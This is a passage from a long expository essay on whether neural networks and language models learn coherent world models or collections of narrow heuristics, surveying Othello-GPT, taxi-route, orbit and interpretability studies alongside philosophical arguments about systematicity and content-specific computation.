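*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed the problem. It found that the network labels discs as "mine" or "yours," from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. With these labels, even linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. A linear probe can do very little computing itself, so the network must have worked out the board. Mitchell was impressed by the finding, and more so after trying and failing, with collaborators, to refute it.

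Interventions showed that the network uses this board. In 1,000 test positions, Nanda and colleagues changed the network's activity so that one disc would count as the other player's, then compared its highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it. An earlier method by Li and colleagues averaged 0.12 errors and worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. The network can't have memorized its responses to those boards, because none of them were in its training data.

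### Many local rules

Othello-GPT tracks the board and uses it, but it could still work out the board piecemeal. The 2024 Othello study mentioned earlier, an interim report by a group of student researchers, concluded that it probably does. For example, one of the network's rules is that if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. This is wrong when B4 or C4 is the player's own, and later layers must then correct the mistake.

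The students also studied how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own discs, and there are 1,036 such patterns. In three of the network's eight layers, the students found single neurons that each detect a group of patterns making the same move legal. These neurons covered 75.2% of all the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. The score is

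F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the neuron's activations that occur when one of its patterns is present, and *R* is the share of boards with those patterns on which it is active. A score above 0.99 means that both shares are above 98%.

These pattern neurons are weak examples of heuristics. A complete list of the patterns is the rule for legal moves written out case by case, and neurons this accurate rarely make mistakes. The A4 rule is a better example because it works only some of the time.

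The students called their conclusion a best guess and could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact method. They warned that Othello-GPT, with 25 million weights, may be much too large for its task, so it might have room to memorize rules that a language model, with far more to learn, would have to compress.

The design of transformers also makes local rules hard to interpret. A person would update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to do this, and an Othello game can have 60, so Othello-GPT has to handle many moves and squares at once. An ordinary Othello program rewritten to run in parallel would also look like a mass of small local checks, even if a programmer had derived them all from one rule.

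Nanda and colleagues found some evidence of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may be using simpler cues once few squares are empty. Even so, editing its internal representation of the board changed its moves late in the game.

### Taxi routes without a coherent map

Researchers can also test whether a network's knowledge is consistent by examining only its outputs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect Four to show that predicting legal moves is not enough to establish this. Players drop discs into seven columns of 1,000 spaces each until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

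They therefore propose two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same situation, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, it should recognize which continuations are possible after only one of them.

The researchers applied these tests to directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, connected them by routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a series of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes, a second on the shortest routes after varying street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

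All three networks gave valid routes for 96 to 99% of new pairs of places. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activity with 91% accuracy. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, it allowed the same continuations only 10% of the time. The network trained on random walks did so 50% of the time. The test is strict, since one mismatch in 30 sampled continuations counts as failure, but Othello-GPT scored 98% on the equivalent test.

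The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even for the network trained on random walks, the resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map came out much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

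A driver with a good map can cope with a detour. To test whether a network could do the same, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen direction with another legal one, selected at random, and let it continue. They did the same with moves in Othello. The table shows how many routes or games remained valid as these changes became more frequent.

| Training data | No changes | 1% of steps | 10% of steps | 50% of steps |
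|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi: shortest routes with imitation traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi: random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello: championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello: random legal games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the students' report. The students studied an Othello network trained on random games. Whatever local rules such a network uses, they combine into a consistent representation of the board that survives constant disruption, so a bag of heuristics can apparently be coherent.

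The difference seems to come mostly from the training data. Expert players avoid bad positions and efficient drivers avoid long routes, so a network trained only on their games or routes gets little information about what to do after a bad move or a wrong turn. The amount of data could also matter, since the random datasets were much larger. But the network trained on imitation traffic still failed on detours, even though it was as large as the one trained on random walks and was trained on ten times as many routes as the one trained on shortest routes.

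Vafa and colleagues found incoherence in language models too. GPT-4, now an old model, solved all their puzzles about seating three people. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, its judgments about further clues matched in only 21% of cases.

### Planetary orbits without gravity

A coherent world model should also help with a different task in the same world. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

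1. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999.
2. They then trained it further to give the force on a planet, using examples of the correct force.
3. They used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers.

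Newton's law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula from each of five samples of the network's answers. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. With a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law in all five samples, so the task was possible. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate heuristics for different parts of the data.

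Their results for Othello are more mixed. When they retrained a network to report the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, as if it had kept only the information needed to predict the next move. But a transformer first trained to predict moves did better on new questions about the board. It correctly identified which color had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same design without that training.

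Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the original setup made Newton's law unnecessarily hard to learn. The orbit network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens rather than as a number, and nothing in the input indicated that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough ordering of these tokens. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

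They gave new networks the coordinates as numbers and added random noise during training to make the networks robust to their own small errors. What these networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. A network with access to 100 earlier positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network with access to only the last two represented the force better than the shape, with an R² for force of about 0.999.

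Basic mechanics explains why two positions favor the force. If *r* now stands for the planet's position and Δ*t* for the time between observations, then for short intervals

*r*(next) ≈ 2*r*(now) − *r*(previous) + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where *a* is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The network already has the two positions, so it needs only the acceleration to predict the next one. With a long history, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, which gave better predictions in these experiments.

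This weakens the conclusion that transformers can learn only heuristics about orbits, because an ellipse is a compact and correct description of every orbit in the data. But Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every star the same gravitational pull, so the network didn't have to account for different masses. They also relied on probes, which showed that the force is present in the network's activity but didn't test whether the network could apply it to a new task, as Vafa and colleagues had.

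Language models have the additional advantage of training on text that explains Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path as a list of 450 positions. They included the force at 10 of these positions, without saying what the numbers were, and asked the models to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. These models date from 2025 and the test covered only five solar systems, but it shows that a model can have a law in its training text and still fail to use it where it applies.

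### The same image from two different networks

Even perfect behavior does not reveal how a network organizes what it has learned. Kumar, Clune and colleagues demonstrate this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its color, so a single image shows everything the network can do.

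The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Nobody had set out to make a skull. The researchers then gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the picture, and the copy looks identical.

The two networks are very different inside. The Picbreeder network uses only 24 distinct patterns. Symmetry appears in its early layers, and it uses the same information for both sides of the skull. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network just distorts the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization fractured, because the network represents one idea in several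 disconnected pieces, and entangled, because those pieces interfere with one another.

They suspect that language models have the same problem. For example, in three attempts at each sum, GPT-3 always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. These results would be expected if the model used different mechanisms for stationery and birds, though we can't tell from the answers alone whether it did. Larger models no longer make many such mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues argue that the fractures could still be there, as they are in the network that draws a perfect skull.

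The position paper describes its domain as a toy one. The trained network had to reproduce one picture, and being easy to modify didn't help it do that. On Picbreeder, visitors kept choosing among modified versions, which favored networks that changed in interesting ways. Language model training differs from both because the same idea comes up in many contexts, so a model can save capacity by reusing one representation of it.

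Claude 3.5 Haiku shows some evidence of such reuse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the same internal machinery was active in all three languages, and separate features selected the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with ones for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does, which makes it less fractured on this measure.

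### Texas, Sacramento and a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin." It could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, as expected if the model used a two-step route. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had identified in a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento." The second step therefore doesn't depend on the city in the question, and it works for more than one state. The model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, much as the variable-lookup network kept its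 first-line heuristic.

Their other well-known example is a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it," and the model's second line ended in "rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance, although it writes one word at a time. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed earlier words in the line as well as the last one. When the researchers inserted features for a different final word in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

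These findings show intermediate steps and planning inside a commercial language model, which the deflationary view doesn't lead us to expect. But the plan for the couplet concerns words, and linking a city to a state and then to a capital uses only a tiny part of a map. Neither experiment tests the coherence of the model's geography the way the taxi study tested directions.

The researchers also selected the examples from their successes. They say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in about half of the poems. In the other cases, the method may have missed something or the model may work differently. The method traces a simplified replacement for the model, but the researchers performed the interventions on the real model, so the interventions are stronger evidence.

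### Why researchers disagree

Mitchell concluded in February 2025 that claims of abstract world models in large language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence." The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku came out a month later, but it wouldn't necessarily change that conclusion. Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board internally and that this representation affects its moves. But she objects that a representation made of many special cases may be hard to adapt to, for example, a 10-by-10 board, whereas a person could immediately apply the same rules there.

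*MetaOthello* is more positive, suggesting that tracking a hidden state is a general property of networks that learn from sequences. It cites similar representations in networks trained on other games, including chess. Its own experiments use versions of Othello in which the same moves lead to different boards, so a network has to represent positions under conflicting rules.

The two views are compatible if a network can track the state of a domain without having a simulator it can adapt to new rules. The evidence for state tracking is strong, at least in small networks, but the evidence for adaptable simulators is much weaker. Experiments on internal activity may not be the only way to find such simulators. A current model can also write down its world model, as Astra did in its symbolic notes on unfamiliar games, and anyone with the games' rules can check the notes against them.

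## Does being made of heuristics rule out general intelligence?

Researchers have found that language models use heuristics to add, and that a small network uses them to track an Othello board. Some people think this nearly rules out general intelligence. In the *Wall Street Journal* column *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’—and It’s Barely Thinking at All*, Mims reports that such findings leave many doubting that AI is anywhere close to AGI. Keyon Vafa, whose team trained networks on taxi routes, told Mims that the phrase "bag of heuristics" described exactly what the team had been trying to express.

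The inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system consists of heuristics and statistical associations.
2. Each of these works only on a narrow range of cases.
3. Therefore the system works only on a narrow range of cases, so it has no general capacity.

The claim that models contain only heuristics is disputable, since the variable-lookup network also learned a general mechanism. A commenter on *maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar objection about models that write reasoning traces. But the post's full title also suggests that a bag of heuristics may be all anyone needs. Someone who believes this can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because inferring what the whole can do from what its parts are requires a separate argument.

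### When narrow parts make a narrow whole

A system made of narrow heuristics isn't necessarily narrow, just as a floor made of tiles that each weigh less than a pound may weigh a ton. Its breadth depends on how the heuristics combine. Each entry in a phrase book works alone, so the book can handle only the questions its entries cover. When several heuristics contribute to each answer, they can cover many more questions, because different combinations can answer different questions.

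Remainders are a simple example. Knowing that a number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 doesn't identify the number, but 15 heuristics, one for each possible remainder when dividing by 3, 5 and 7, can together identify any of the 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 numbers from 0 to 104. Another 11 heuristics, for division by 11, raise the total to 1,155 numbers.

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe the heuristic exclusion fallacy, which is to conclude that an answer doesn't come from a reliable process because a simple heuristic that contributed to it would be unreliable by itself. They point out that this inference is often sensible with people. A teacher who finds that a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problem. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a rough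 estimate with a rule about last digits, and each made up for the other's limits.

John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, also depends on the difference between a part and the whole. A person who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that following rules isn't enough for understanding. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies that the intelligence is in the rulebook, or in the rulebook together with whatever carries out its instructions. It uses the example of arithmetic, which has infinitely many possible questions. No finite book could list all the answers, so a book that handled every question would need a method that generalizes. This is a good reason to examine the whole system, but it applies only if the system handles every question.

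### An adder made of separate checks

The parallel adder in computer hardware is a general method that looks like a collection of narrow ones. Adding column by column is slow because each column needs the carry from the one before. A parallel adder is faster because it works on every column at once.

Consider an adder for two-digit binary numbers, whose digits stand for twos and ones. In binary, 3 is 11, 1 is 01 and 4 is 100. Write the first number as *pq* and the second as *rs*, so that *p* and *r* are the twos digits and *q* and *s* are the ones digits. The circuit makes eleven checks simultaneously:

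| Digit of the answer | The digit is 1 if at least one of these checks succeeds |
|---|---|
| Fours | *p* and *r* are 1; *p*, *q* and *s* are 1; *r*, *q* and *s* are 1 |
| Twos | *p* is 1, *r* and *q* are 0; *p* is 1, *r* and *s* are 0; *r* is 1, *p* and *q* are 0; *r* is 1, *p* and *s* are 0; *q* and *s* are 1, *p* and *r* are 0; all four are 1 |
| Ones | *q* is 1 and *s* is 0; *q* is 0 and *s* is 1 |

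For 3 + 1, the digits *p*, *q* and *s* are 1 and *r* is 0. None of the checks for the ones or twos digit succeeds, so both digits are 0. The check that *p*, *q* and *s* are all 1 succeeds, so the fours digit is 1. The answer is 100 in binary, or 4.

The circuit gets all sixteen possible sums right, but someone who found these checks in a network one at a time might well take them for a bag of heuristics. The check that gave the 1 in this example succeeds in only two of the sums, 3 + 1 and 3 + 3. No check computes a carry as a separate step, and none uses the result of another.

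All eleven checks follow from a short rule. A digit of the answer is 1 if its column contains an odd number of 1s, counting any carry. A column receives a carry if some column to its right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one 1. The fours column therefore receives a carry if the twos column has two 1s, or if the ones column has two 1s and the twos column has at least one. The three checks in the table's first row cover these conditions.

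The same rule gives the checks for numbers of any length. Complexity theorists call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can write out the circuit for every input length. In a uniform family, the general procedure is the rule that generates the checks, and no individual check contains it.

The number of checks also depends on how many layers the circuit has. In the flat form above, the leading digit for two eight-digit numbers needs 2⁸ − 1 = 255 checks. If an extra layer first computes which columns contain at least one 1, eight checks are enough. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes much of its input in parallel, so finding hundreds of local patterns in one, as researchers did in Othello-GPT, doesn't by itself rule out a general method.

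### When no short rule connects the checks

This defense works only if a short rule generates the checks. A network that links telephone area codes to cities, for example, needs a separate association for each code, because knowing that 212 is in New York doesn't help locate 312. However many codes the network learns, it will have no basis for locating one that was missing from its training data.

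The defense also fails if the checks cover only common cases. Without the check that *p*, *q* and *s* are 1, the adder gives 3 + 1 = 0, but it still gets the other fifteen sums right, including 1 + 3 = 4. If 3 + 1 rarely came up in training or testing, the error might go unnoticed.

Even when a short rule fits, it may describe only what the researcher understands. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem that a network can count as running almost any suitable algorithm if the way of matching its internal states to the algorithm's steps is complicated enough. The paper suggests that testing the network on new versions of the task is a better test. For example, a network with a general method for judging whether things are the same should still be able to do so with shapes and arrows. If it can't, it represents sameness only within a limited domain.

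By that standard, the two-digit adder is not fully general either, because it can't add three-digit numbers. An engineer who knows the rule can build a larger circuit, but the circuit can't extend itself. A trained network shows more generality if it learns correct checks for cases that the researchers withheld from training. The small networks that learned modular addition eventually did this.

### Shea's distinction

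Calling a method a heuristic can mean that it sometimes gives wrong answers or that it works only for particular contents. The philosopher Nicholas Shea defines content dependence more exactly in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021). He calls a step in a computation content-specific if it leads from truths to other truths, or to likely truths, only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. For example, going straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is content-specific because it works only if dogs bark. Learning that step doesn't teach a system anything about whether parrots fly.

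Inferring "Abe flies" from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" doesn't depend on anything specific to sparrows, because the same step works for robins. In Shea's example, it leads from "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat" to "Oleg is skittish." Shea calls this kind of inference non-content-specific. It doesn't require algebraic variables, since it can operate directly on representations of sparrows and Abe.

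Content dependence and reliability can vary separately:

| Method | Same steps whatever the content? | Always right? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up one-digit sums in a stored table | No | Yes |
| Going from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" | No | No |
| Making a verb agree with the nearest noun | Yes | No |
| Column addition | Yes | Yes |

Asking whether a model uses "a heuristic or an algorithm" conflates how often a method fails with how widely it applies. The nearest-noun method applies even to nouns the model has seldom encountered, though it often gives the wrong answer. The table of sums never fails, but its entry for 6 + 9 can't be used to work out 7 + 9. A skeptic who has found mistakes therefore still has to show that the method depends on content, and one who has found a stored table still has to show that some cases are missing from it.

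The answer can also depend on which level of the system one examines. Shea notes that a network may link pictures to the label "train" by a content-specific step, although the computer carries out that step with arithmetic that works the same way for any numbers. In the adder, the lower level is the specific one, because each check tests for particular digits while the whole circuit applies one rule to every pair of numbers.

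Shea sees strengths and weaknesses in both content-specific and general computation. Content-specific computation is fast once learned, but it needs a lot of training and separate machinery for different cases. If the right response depends on a long sequence of earlier events, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. General methods avoid that problem but may have to search a huge number of stored facts for the relevant ones. In Shea's account, people use concepts in both kinds of computation. A person recognizes a cat by its shape and texture, then reasons about cats with steps that would work for any animal. Since people also use content-specific steps, finding such steps in a model doesn't distinguish it from a person.

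Language models show evidence of both kinds of computation. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study in which Feucht and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary sums and questions such as which month is eight months after June. The model converted June to 6 and added 8 to get 14, which later layers turned into February. The researchers had expected it to add months on a circle with twelve positions. The model did the addition with the same 28 neurons in layer 18 that it used for ordinary sums and for questions about weekdays and hours. The addition step is therefore not specific to months, though converting names into numbers and back is.

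Counting gives a less favorable result. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models to count the items in lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. The lists had clear separators, no duplicates and no items to leave out. The gap between each model's accuracy on its best and worst type of item was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

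Difficulty separating some kinds of items doesn't fully explain the gap. Putting tags around each item nearly eliminated it for DeepSeek but left it almost unchanged for o3 and Claude. Using lists with equal numbers of tokens didn't remove the gap either, and letting o3 reason for longer tended to widen it. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models only approximate algorithms, and that how well they do so depends on the content.

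That is a fair description of the models' outputs, but it doesn't show what happens inside them. A model could have a general counting mechanism that other mechanisms sometimes override, as knowledge about the world can override the circuit for syllogisms. People's beliefs also affect their logical reasoning. Researchers would need to intervene inside the models to tell whether the mechanism is missing or overridden, and this study examined only the answers. All four models also date from 2025 or earlier.

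### Theories of intelligence with many parts

Some well-known theories hold that general intelligence consists of limited parts. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind as many simple processes, called agents. One agent, Builder, stacks a child's blocks using other agents that find a block, grasp it, move it and let go. Builder only switches these agents on and off, and none of them knows what a tower is, yet to an observer Builder seems to know how to make one. Minsky thought that intelligence came from the variety of such parts rather than from one perfect principle.

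The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes human judgment as an "adaptive toolbox" of fast heuristics, each suited to certain environments. One of them, take-the-best, can be used to guess which of two cities is larger. A person checks clues, such as whether a city is the national capital, in order of how well each predicts size, then stops at the first clue that favors one city and ignores the rest. In a well-known simulation, this did as well as or better than multiple regression, which weighs all the clues, so simple methods can be good ones. But take-the-best applies to anything that can be compared by a ranked list of clues, which makes it far more general than a neuron that responds to subtractions with results from 150 to 180. Gigerenzer's theory also requires people to pick the right heuristic for the situation.

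In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to AI. He argued that a growing collection of specialized services could provide general capabilities without any single general agent. One service might translate documents and another might design circuits. Some services would develop new ones, which would allow the collection to take on tasks nobody had planned for.

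These theories make it reasonable to think that narrow parts can form a general system, but they don't show that a given model has the necessary organization. Queloz and Beckmann discuss an older model, GPT-4o, that didn't use its knowledge of rhyme while writing a poem. It correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme. But when it completed a poem whose first line ended with "out," it ended the third line with "soft." When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

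A model can sometimes improve by coordinating the abilities it already has, without gaining new ones. In a study by Venhoff and colleagues (2026), also described by Queloz and Beckmann, the reasoning traces of a trained model consisted of a small set of moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The patterns of activity behind these moves were already present in the base model. The researchers trained a simple classifier to choose the next move and pushed the base model's activity toward the pattern for that move. This closed most of the performance gap between the two models, so much of what the base model lacked was a way to choose among moves it could already make.

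A system can also be limited because it lacks certain parts. In *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's later work, Sarah Fisher argues that language models lack the experiential systems that human concepts draw on. According to Shea's summary in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, the missing parts Fisher identified include sensorimotor representations and a mental map of space. Fisher leaves open whether language models are general reasoners or special-purpose systems. This kind of argument is more informative than saying that a model consists of heuristics, because it identifies a missing part and suggests tasks on which its absence should matter.

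### Systematicity and the demand for one learner

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a different reason why a system's makeup matters. Anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry." They called this property systematicity. A symbolic system has it because the same words and grammatical rule produce both sentences. Separate heuristics could cover one sentence but not the other, just as the adder with a deleted check gets 1 + 3 right but 3 + 1 wrong.

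Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network either fails to explain systematicity or does so only by implementing a classical symbolic system. The second possibility was a serious problem for people who wanted neural networks to replace symbolic theories of thought. But it does little to support the deflationary view, because a network that had learned to implement a general symbolic system would have the capacity in question.

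Experiments have produced mixed results. Millière and Buckner report that, on artificial tests, standard transformers were nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures but failed almost completely when they had to produce new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later researchers traced some of these failures to accidental features of the tests, and removing those features significantly improved the transformers' performance.

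Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on many small invented languages so that it would learn to infer the rules of a new one from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy and made some of the same mistakes. Critics found that it still failed on simple variations, including more repetitions than its training had included. Whether these failures count against it depends partly on whether one compares it with an ideal symbolic system or with people, who aren't perfectly systematic either.

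*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that much of the evidence that people think with symbols is now weaker, because modern neural networks behave in similar ways. But it also argues that symbolic explanations are still useful. It uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries it out. Logic or grammar may explain what a network has learned to approximate even if no part of it manipulates symbols.

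Other critics require a single system that can learn new skills. Chollet, for example, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns them. By this standard, a thousand excellent services together lack general intelligence if people have to build the next one. Watson fell short in this way because engineers had to adapt it for each new field.

Drexler's collection might meet this demand if its development services worked without people. The collection would then be a general learner, even though no single service would be. Current agents also add narrow tools to themselves as they need them, on a small scale. Astra, for example, wrote a route-finder and a patrol predictor for an unfamiliar maze game. But its weights didn't change, so these programs would help in a later game only if the harness had saved them. A critic who requires lasting learning inside the model will say Astra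 didn't meet the demand.

### "It only predicts tokens"

The redescription fallacy is the similar mistake of concluding that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it can't reason. The conclusion wouldn't follow even for a base model, which has had no training beyond prediction.

A training objective determines which outputs score better, but not how the network produces them. The variable-lookup network, for example, had the same objective throughout training, while its method changed from guessing to using shortcuts to following the chain of assignments. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Beckmann and Queloz, also uses grokking to argue that a model's training task reveals little about how it performs that task.

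Saying that a model "just multiplies matrices" has the same problem at another level. Queloz and Beckmann note that this description is equally true when the model gives an accurate diagnosis and when it gives a ridiculous one, so it can't explain the difference. In Marr's terms, "it predicts tokens" describes the problem the model was trained to solve, and "it multiplies matrices" describes something close to the implementation. The dispute about heuristics concerns the level between them, which is the procedure the model uses to solve the problem. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that much discussion of language models confuses these levels, and that nobody has yet identified the right level for describing the models' procedures.

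Facts about a model's training can still suggest what it has probably learned, which researchers can then check. The networks trained on efficient taxi routes did badly after wrong turns, while the one trained on random walks did well, although all of them learned by predicting the next direction. Millière and Buckner also point out that a model's ability to suggest plausible chess moves is less mysterious if its training data included thousands of games.

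### What the parts predict

A skeptic can accept that narrow parts may form a general system but argue that its composition still matters, because knowing the parts helps predict where the system will fail. Suppose an examiner tests the complete adder and the one with the deleted check on every sum except 3 + 1. Both score 100%. Only someone who has examined the checks will know not to trust the second adder on 3 + 1. A language model faces far more possible problems than any test can include, and the problems that tests leave out are often rare in its training data too.

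This is the strongest deflationary reply, and several experiments support it. Queloz and Beckmann cite a 2025 study by Eshuijs and colleagues, who trained the small model GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did this reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in one kind of review. Replacing an actor's name with one associated with the opposite verdict often reversed the model's answer. The model's accuracy on ordinary reviews did not reveal this weakness, but researchers who knew the heuristic could tell exactly which change to try.

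Ríos-García and colleagues also found that further training on data unrelated to counting changed which kinds of items a model counted badly. If a model used one procedure to count everything, such training might make it better or worse overall, but there would be no obvious reason for the errors to move from one kind of item to another. A company that had tested its software on lists of chemicals might therefore have to retest it after an apparently unrelated update.

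Queloz and Beckmann use a doctor's decision to explain why past scores aren't enough. A model may have scored 95% on a test of diagnosis, but the doctor is consulting it about an unusual patient. She could look for its results on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the disease, which she is still trying to identify. She needs to know whether the process behind the answer suits this patient.

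Internal evidence can also be reassuring. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its answer depended on internal features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the description hadn't named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fit its other main hypothesis, a disorder of the bile system. This supports trusting the model in similar cases, though not trusting its medical judgment in general.

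A skeptic can't make useful predictions, however, without knowing which heuristics a system uses and how they combine. Someone who knows only that the system is a "bag of heuristics" can predict only that it will fail somewhere, which is also true of people. Vafa told Mims that long lists of rules of thumb could explain why models struggle even slightly outside their training, and cited the taxi network's trouble with detours. Later work on that network suggests a more specific cause of that trouble.

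Queloz and Beckmann report that they and André Freitas recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from the network's internal activity. The signal marking the taxi's current position on that map became too weak when a destination was twice as far away as those in training, or when researchers forced detours. Noise could then activate the wrong intersection, and the network would choose an impossible turn. If this is right, the impossible streets in the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the network's routes came from errors in using its internal map, rather than from lacking one. Training the network to track its position better would fix this, and might be easier than teaching it the city again.

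The skeptic's prediction about detours was still correct. An accurate map inside the network doesn't help a passenger if the network can't keep track of its location when a road is closed.

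## What happens when familiar problems are changed?

The taxi networks looked competent until researchers forced them off their usual routes. Researchers test language models similarly, by taking a problem that models solve well and changing the wording, the numbers or one assumption while keeping its logic. A general procedure should still work after the change, while a heuristic that fits only the familiar version should fail. Much of the behavioral evidence for the deflationary view comes from these tests, though many of them used models that companies have since replaced.

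### Test questions in the training data

Altered problems also guard against contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems but has also memorized the answers to a random 30%. Its expected score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. Outsiders usually can't correct for this in a commercial model. But if researchers change the numbers in each problem, a memorized answer will usually be wrong.

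Keeping the test private also helps, but only partly. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that a model can overfit to a test without memorizing its questions, if the public practice problems are similar enough to the private ones. They cite the case mentioned earlier, in which Gemini 3 already knew the color code of an ARC test. They couldn't determine whether this overfitting was accidental or intentional, or how much it had raised scores. Changing an assumption in a problem is a harder test than changing its numbers, because a model that knows the type of problem would keep its advantage if only the numbers changed.

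### Addition in base nine

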